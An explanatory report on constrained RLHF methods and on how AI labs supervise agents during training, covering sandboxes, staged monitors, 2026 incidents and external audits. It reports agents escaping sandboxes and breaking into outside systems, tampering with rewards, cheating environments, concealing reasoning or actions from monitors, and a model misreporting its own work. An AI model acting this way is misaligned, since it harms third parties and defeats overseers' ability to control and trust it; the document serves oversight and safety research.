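Here $\bar{C}$ is the average cost of a sample of answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of their costs, and $K$ shrinks as the samples grow. With training batches of 100 answers, a test set of 4,000 and a tolerated error of 10%, $K$ is about 0.56. If the standard deviation is 4, the average cost has to be about 2.2 points below the limit.

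The researchers trained a small model 30 times with a tolerated error of 10%, and it met the limit every time. Thirty successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, so the result narrowly supports the promised rate. However, every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show that the test can reject an unsafe model.

In a separate experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, the researchers tried five limits from 0 down to −12. Safe RLHF failed to meet the two strictest, while HC-RLHF met all five, with one training run per limit. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF's answer for helpfulness in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30. For harmlessness, it preferred HC-RLHF's answer in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29, a difference close to what chance could produce.

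A limit of zero also means less here than in Safe RLHF, because Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the scores would fit them equally well if 5 were added to each. Zero therefore need not mark the line between harmless and harmful answers, and the test can certify that a model's average score is below zero without showing that its typical answer is safe.

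### Multipliers inside a group of answers

Many developers now fine-tune language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). As *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) explains, the algorithm generates several answers to the same prompt and compares their scores. Each answer's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{average of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}.$$

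Some methods calculate an answer's advantage by subtracting the mean score of a group of answers to the same prompt, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. This saves training a separate network to predict future rewards, but the division can cancel the effect of a Lagrange multiplier. Suppose a model gives four equally helpful answers to a prompt, and one of them is harmful, with a cost of 1. If the score is the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, the harmful answer scores $\lambda$ points below the others. The standard deviation is also proportional to $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ cancels. The harmful answer has an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others has 0.58, whether the multiplier is 1 or 10.

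When the answers also differ in helpfulness, the multiplier has some effect, but not the intended one. Girgis, de Schaetzen and Rowe (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that changing the multiplier on one constraint also changes the relative weights of the reward and the other constraints, because they all share the same denominator. They report that their corrected version satisfied its constraints better on a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematical reasoning task, and performed the tasks as well or better. None of these tests involved harmful answers.

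*Safety as a Budget* (2026) uses constrained GRPO to limit harmful answers from models that read both images and text. It keeps the multiplier's effect in the advantage and also corrects for bias in the program that scores harm. Suppose the budget allows 8% harmful answers and 5% of the model's answers are harmful, but the scorer measures 10%. The multiplier keeps rising even though the model is within budget. If the scorer underestimates harm, the multiplier can fall to zero while the model is over budget.

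This can be corrected by labeling a few hundred training answers and fitting a curve that converts the scorer's output into the rate of harm found in the labels. On prompts outside the training set, harmful answers fell from 8.9% with ordinary GRPO to 4.8% with this correction, and the rate improved in every training run. The gains were largest for attacks hidden in images and on an unfamiliar benchmark. A language model, Qwen3.8-Max, supplied the labels for both the correction and the final evaluation, so any kind of harm it fails to detect would be missing from both.

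### Keeping a reward model within its reliable range

Constraints can also address a problem with the reward model. Training a language model to raise a learned score usually improves its answers at first, but beyond some point the score keeps rising while people's opinion of the answers falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. For example, a model may learn to give long answers or invent facts because they make it sound expert. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied over-optimisation using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), they found that larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

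In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) looked for the score at which each reward stops being useful, which they call its proxy point, and used it as a constraint. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same purpose, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic measures of text quality instead of human ratings.

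Training on either reward alone made the quality measure rise and then fall. The best stopping points changed when training used both rewards, because the two scores are correlated. Limits found for each reward separately will therefore be wrong for training on both.

The best method keeps the model as close as possible to its starting version while requiring both scores to equal their proxy points. The multipliers can be negative, so a score that rises too high is penalised. This method ended with higher quality than ordinary PPO, even though both methods had ten preliminary runs for tuning. It also remained more stable when training lasted three times as long. Another version maximised the rewards subject to upper limits but did less well, probably because its training was unstable.

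The exact limits mattered. Moving both 10% lower made quality level off too early, and moving them 10% higher allowed over-optimisation again. Finding the right values requires measuring true quality repeatedly during training, which takes a lot of work if people have to do it. The researchers reduced this work with a search that adjusts the limits during a single run, although in one example it settled on a pair that wasn't the best. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the approach to a single learned reward model. The original tests don't show how well the approach works with many rewards or a large model.

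### Staying within the limit during training

The methods above aim for a safe model at the end of training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires every version used during training to meet its constraints, because people may evaluate or deploy those versions too. This requirement matters more if the model can act through tools while it learns.

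Their method uses a log barrier. If $m_i(\pi)$ is the margin by which a policy meets constraint $i$, the algorithm maximises

$$J_r(\pi) + \eta \sum_i \log m_i(\pi).$$

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as a margin approaches zero. With $\eta = 0.1$, the strength of the push away from the boundary is 0.2 when the margin is 0.5, and 10 when it is 0.01. A large update could still jump across the boundary, so the algorithm also limits each step so that no margin shrinks by more than half. A margin of 0.4 can fall to 0.2 in one step and 0.1 in the next, but it cannot reach zero.

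The algorithm learns directly from people's judgments, without a reward model. It slightly changes the language model's parameters in many random directions, and evaluators compare the altered models' answers with the original's. The method is "zeroth-order", meaning it estimates slopes from these comparisons instead of calculating them. Because people see the altered models' answers, the changes have to be small enough that those models also satisfy the constraints.

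Evaluators also judge whether individual answers are safe, which gives an estimate of each margin. The algorithm uses the low end of each margin's plausible range, so it is more conservative when the estimate is less certain.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every original and altered policy stays within its constraints. They assume that training starts from a model known to be safe by some margin, and that people's answers follow a known formula. They also assume that the designer knows how quickly changing the parameters can affect the averages, and that near the boundary there is always a change that improves every constraint close to being broken.

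The guarantee requires a huge number of judgments. The bound on human queries has two main terms,

$$\varepsilon^{-8} + d^5\varepsilon^{-7},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted shortfall in reward and $d$ is here the number of trainable parameters. Halving the shortfall multiplies the first term by 256. Increasing the parameters from 8 to 8,000 multiplies the second by a million billion.

The researchers tested the method on a 3-billion-parameter language model, but trained only eight parameters. They used Safe RLHF's reward and cost models to simulate the human evaluators, and compared the method with a primal-dual method, a kind of Lagrangian method.

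| | Log barrier | Primal-dual |
|---|---|---|
| Policies outside the limit | None | 43.5% |
| Worst safety margin | +0.025 | −0.51 |
| Final helpfulness (2.39 at the start of the log-barrier runs) | 2.74 | 2.94 |

The gain in helpfulness was therefore about a third smaller with the log barrier. The primal-dual policies that met the limit had an average helpfulness of 2.86, so a developer who can train in isolation and then select a safe version might still prefer the primal-dual method. If harm during training matters, the log barrier is clearly better in this experiment. But each method was run only three times, and each run used up to about 157 million simulated judgments for its 300 updates, more than any team of people could supply.

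### What an average limit allows

The constraint in Chen and colleagues' experiment is also an average, so a policy that meets the limit can still give harmful answers. Safe RLHF has the further problem that harmless answers have negative costs, so a very safe answer can offset a harmful one, whereas a safe step in Safety Gym adds nothing to the total. If the cost model scores 70% of a language model's answers at −6 and 30% at +4, the average is −3. This meets even the stricter limit from Safe RLHF's later rounds, although the cost model rates 30% of the answers as harmful.

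The average also depends on which prompts the developer includes. If one prompt in 1,000 asks for help making a weapon, and the model always gives it, the overall rate of harmful answers could be as low as 0.1%, which would pass a limit of 1%. After release, a malicious user can ask only the dangerous question. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes the same mix of prompts in training and deployment, and that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection.

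Counting harmful answers also gives an insult the same weight as instructions for a weapon. Safe RLHF's rankings capture some differences in severity, but labellers rank only answers to the same prompt. The rankings are therefore weak evidence about whether a bad answer about weapons or a bad answer about a neighbour should have the higher cost.

The score can be wrong as well. In the third round of Safe RLHF, the cost model misclassified about 14% of test answers as safe or unsafe, while people judged only 2.45% of the final model's answers harmful. A scorer with that many errors can't measure such a low rate of harm on its own. Training can also favour the kinds of harm the scorer misses, as it did with the Road Runner blocker. Safe RLHF reduces the risk by collecting new labels each round. Bista recommends testing the finished system with new human judgments and adversarial prompts rather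 than relying on its learned score.

Stricter constraints can keep low-cost answers from offsetting harmful ones in the average. A limit of zero on conditional value at risk, here the average cost of the worst tenth of answers, would reject the model with 30% harmful answers, because that average is +4. RAD, a 2026 successor to HC-RLHF, constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. But these limits apply to the learned score, so they don't prevent harmful answers that the cost model rates as safe.

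## How do AI laboratories supervise agents during training runs?

An agent that runs programs and opens web pages can do more damage outside the laboratory while it trains than a language model that only writes answers. AI laboratories therefore train such agents inside isolated computer systems, use automated monitors to read their actions and reasoning, and keep people on call who can stop a run. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026 to strengthen these safeguards. Most of what outsiders know about this supervision comes from the companies themselves.

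### How an agent trains with tools

Each episode starts with a task, such as repairing a program or finding a fact. The model writes some reasoning, known as its chain of thought, and then a command, such as running a file or opening a web page. Software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's text, and the model continues from there. At the end a grader, which may be an automatic test or another language model, gives the outcome a score that serves as the reward.

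An agent's commands run in a sandbox. In an August 2026 account of a security breach, OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers that restrict which code a model can run and whether its actions can affect the outside world.

A laboratory can use network settings to cut the sandbox off from the internet, or to allow contact only with certain systems and other agents. If the settings are correct, forbidden connections fail. The laboratory can also limit the scope of the task, meaning the actions the agent has permission to take. Scope is much harder to enforce with settings, because a sandbox that lets an agent delete files will also let it delete the wrong ones.

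Agents sometimes break these limits because doing so raises their reward. Suppose an agent has to answer a question from a file that someone forgot to include. If it reports the problem, it scores 0, but if it breaks into another system and finds the answer, it scores 1, so training reinforces only the break-in. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that environments like this, where an agent can cheat or has to cheat to succeed, contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour.

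In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the best-known breach of the year. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the agents were trying to complete cybersecurity evaluations. An evaluation measures what a model can do and needn't change it, so the breach didn't happen in training. But training and evaluation both use sandboxes, and the breach led OpenAI to change how it trains models.

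### Containment

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes research, which includes training, from use by employees and release to the public. During training the company is less certain how the model will behave, so it relies more on sandboxes and monitors.

After the July breach, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then allowed workloads back one by one. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold.

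The same post describes network controls designed so that an agent must get past more than one of them to reach the internet. If an agent could get past each of two barriers once in 1,000 attempts, and the failures were independent, it would get past both once in a million. A flaw in a service that both barriers rely on could make them fail together, and OpenAI removed some shared services for similar reasons.

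OpenAI later removed live internet access from the training of its most capable models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the agents still have browsers and coding tools, but they use a stored copy of web material and can communicate only with authorised agents. An agent can therefore learn to browse without touching a real website, but like a robot trained in simulation, it may later meet situations that the copy doesn't include.

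Some people close to the work had doubted that this was practical. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who explained that training needs many different resources and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that disconnecting the data centres would in effect mean moving the research teams into them. He also questioned whether the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company that did it alone. The stored web avoids part of this burden because only the agents lose internet access.

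### Monitors and the people they alert

OpenAI monitors agents in several stages. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. When one flags something suspicious, automated investigators use more computing power to examine the agent's commands, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

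The stages are a compromise between cost and accuracy. Suppose that 100 out of a million episodes contain a serious violation. The first stage catches 99 of them and also flags 0.1% of the harmless episodes, which is about 1,000 false alarms. The second stage keeps 95% of the real violations and dismisses 99% of the false alarms. People then review about 104 alerts, of which 94 are real. Six violations are missed, including one that the first stage didn't flag and that a better second stage couldn't recover.

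OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system finding concerning activity. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm; otherwise, they should pause the activity. Nearly an hour could therefore pass between detection and the pause. Because this kind of supervisor monitors activity without blocking it, the sandbox has to contain the agent during that time.

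OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its 2026 models. Its earlier monitoring concentrated on training runs for the most capable models and on use by employees, and didn't cover every training run with tools. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors.

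Anthropic built a classifier for its internal evaluations that looks for attempts to escape the test environment or signs of unexpected internet access. When it finds one, it intervenes before the command runs, blocking it, ending the task and alerting a person. Anthropic then built a similar classifier for training, with changes meant to avoid rewarding the model for evading it.

### Anthropic's pause

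Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, all during third-party evaluations. It responded partly by pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The company told Axios that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). By 31 August most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed human review and others needed a better version of the classifier.

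In February, Anthropic had already discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that never mentioned one, and it was earning a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from before it learned these habits, and changed the training environments to keep it from learning them again.

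By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt its checking process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults ranging from broken tasks to rewards a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated them only after repairs. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use longer. The labelling mistakes in Road Runner did similar damage on a much smaller scale.

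To find out how much these faults matter, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It would also tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved less.

This is good evidence that rewarding an agent for cheating can make it more dangerous in other settings, because the comparison includes the same model before and after. It is weaker evidence about what caused the July incidents, since Anthropic only suspects a connection and doesn't consider cheating in training the sole cause. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and that reducing cheating in training gets harder as models advance.

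### The training run of 20 September

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got out of an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. A configuration error had given the agent limited internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that it reached another organisation's chatbot. OpenAI says it contained the incident.

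The company then paused training and internal use of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that both resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. By that count, the pause started on the day of the breach.

OpenAI used part of the pause to have its own models attack the training environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these agents escaped from virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated. They also found flaws in almost every service that still provided a limited connection to the internet. OpenAI says it repaired its systems and reported the flaws in other people's software.

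More reassuringly, OpenAI says the attacking agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from the monitors. But a harder route may still exist, and a more capable model might find it. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's statement that it has reserved substantial computing power to continue the attacks, which makes sense when the agents keep improving.

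Training resumed without live internet access. OpenAI plans to keep it that way until better safeguards justify a change, though Engadget notes that the company hasn't described those safeguards. According to InfoCom, Anthropic began restricting its newest models' internet access about two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy on 23 October.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September. According to the blogger thezvi's post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest in tests than its predecessor about what it had done, and it acted without asking permission. The pause did not cover this model's training. OpenAI hopes to train new models from the same base, so the earlier warning about testing many candidates applies to them.

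### Should the monitor's verdict affect the reward?

When a monitor catches an agent cheating, the laboratory could reduce the agent's reward. This teaches the agent to avoid that kind of cheating, but it also selects for cheating that the monitor misses, as happened in Road Runner.

Suppose an agent has two ways to cheat, both of which earn a reward of 1, and the monitor recognises only one of them. If the laboratory penalises the episodes that the monitor flags, training makes the recognised way less likely and the other more likely. If the laboratory discards those episodes instead, training no longer pushes the agent away from the recognised way, but it still reinforces the other. Discarding episodes therefore reduces the pressure to evade the monitor but does not remove it. If someone knows about both ways, it is better to repair the environment so that neither earns a reward.

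The problem is particularly serious for the chain of thought. Researchers have found that penalising a model for what a monitor reads there can make the chain of thought less informative, because the model may stop mentioning the behaviour but continue it. OpenAI therefore recommends that automated graders never see the model's reasoning. A grader can still penalise a bad action, while a separate monitor reads the reasoning and alerts people. Anthropic tries to follow the same rule, but found in spring 2026 that configuration errors had exposed the chain of thought to training in a fraction of its runs. It has since added technical measures to prevent this.

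Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough to keep it informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control the reasoning they do write. A model that is good at either can more easily leave a monitor with nothing useful to read. Base models that were better at predicting text were also better at reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could both increase control over written reasoning. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. OpenAI's classifiers for internal activity don't depend on what the model writes, so they may become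 more important.

### Safety cases for training

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power often have to write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea before deployment. It proposes that a laboratory should need structured safety documentation before it continues any reinforcement learning run on its most capable models. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a long-term aim and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as in older industries.

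Under the guidelines, automated and human reviewers should remove tasks that reward cheating from the training data, and graders should penalise attempts to exploit the environment. Developers should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the laboratory should attack its own sandboxes with partly trained versions of the model, and store what agents did in records that nobody can alter.

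Monitors should watch the run live and miss as little as possible. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This fixes a weakness of the August arrangement, in which the pause depended on people responding. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should each be able to veto a run. The managers responsible for the run should also answer for its safety in their performance reviews. If a model turns out to be misaligned, the laboratory should be able to trace everything it has influenced, including other models whose training data it generated or graded.

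thezvi welcomes the list but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He would like a laboratory to treat an attempted breach as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. His suggestion would help with rare failures, since attempts are more common than successes. The Pong agent's attempts, for example, showed that it was still dangerous at a time when its blocker was preventing every catastrophe.

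### What outsiders have checked

David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring in July and August 2026. Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that they had access to the company's code, the monitors' instructions and about a dozen staff. They examined the system that monitors the agents employees use, as it stood on 21 July, and found several new weaknesses. The review didn't cover the safeguards OpenAI announced in August.

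CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports METR's estimate that only 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal traffic from agents using the stronger models was eligible for monitoring. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of recent actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked the fixes. METR gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a summary. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and METR couldn't independently disclose anything OpenAI removed.

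Rein had carried out a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, which also concerned agents in internal use. METR (2026) reports new weaknesses there too, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's own risk report.

Outside checks of training began only in November, when OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will send a team of six for four months to examine, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their safeguards and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi considers the organisations credible but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information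 from its reports, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

### Are these limits constraints in the mathematical sense?

No laboratory appears to have published the limits on its training runs as a constrained Markov decision process, with a defined cost and a numerical limit on that cost. None appears to report the share of violations that its training monitors detect, or the number of violations per training step, which is the cost rate that researchers use for simulated robots.

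A rule such as "no access to the live internet" resembles a hard constraint, because a single breach can stop the run. But the training algorithm doesn't search for policies that satisfy the rule. Network restrictions and people enforce it from outside the algorithm, while graders discourage some violations through the reward.

People also disagree about whether the limit should be zero. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, criticises OpenAI for assuming that training must go ahead and then trying to minimise the number of incidents. He thinks the company should first guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems. thezvi replies that some expected damage could be acceptable if it were limited and OpenAI paid for it, but not if it could be catastrophic. This is the earlier choice between a price and a hard constraint, and it depends on whether anyone can reliably estimate the maximum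 damage.

The figures that are public measure other things:

| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | Anthropic | Training environments flagged for faults during the April freeze |
| 75% to 94% | METR and Redwood Research, in CNA | Internal agent traffic eligible for monitoring |
| About 20% | OpenAI | Computing cost of monitoring, relative to the activity monitored |
| More than 100 | OpenAI, in The Tribune | Organisations informed of unauthorised activity by its agents |

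The last figure is the closest to a count of violations, but it is from a broad review of OpenAI's models and counts organisations, not incidents. Even a complete list of detected incidents wouldn't be enough to establish the true number of violations, because that also depends on the monitor's detection rate. If a monitor found 19 violations in 100 million training steps, the true number would be about 20 at a detection rate of 95%, but about 38 at a rate of 50%. A laboratory could estimate the rate by planting known violations among its training records and counting how many the monitor finds, although it would learn little about how well the monitor detects kinds of violation that nobody thought to plant.
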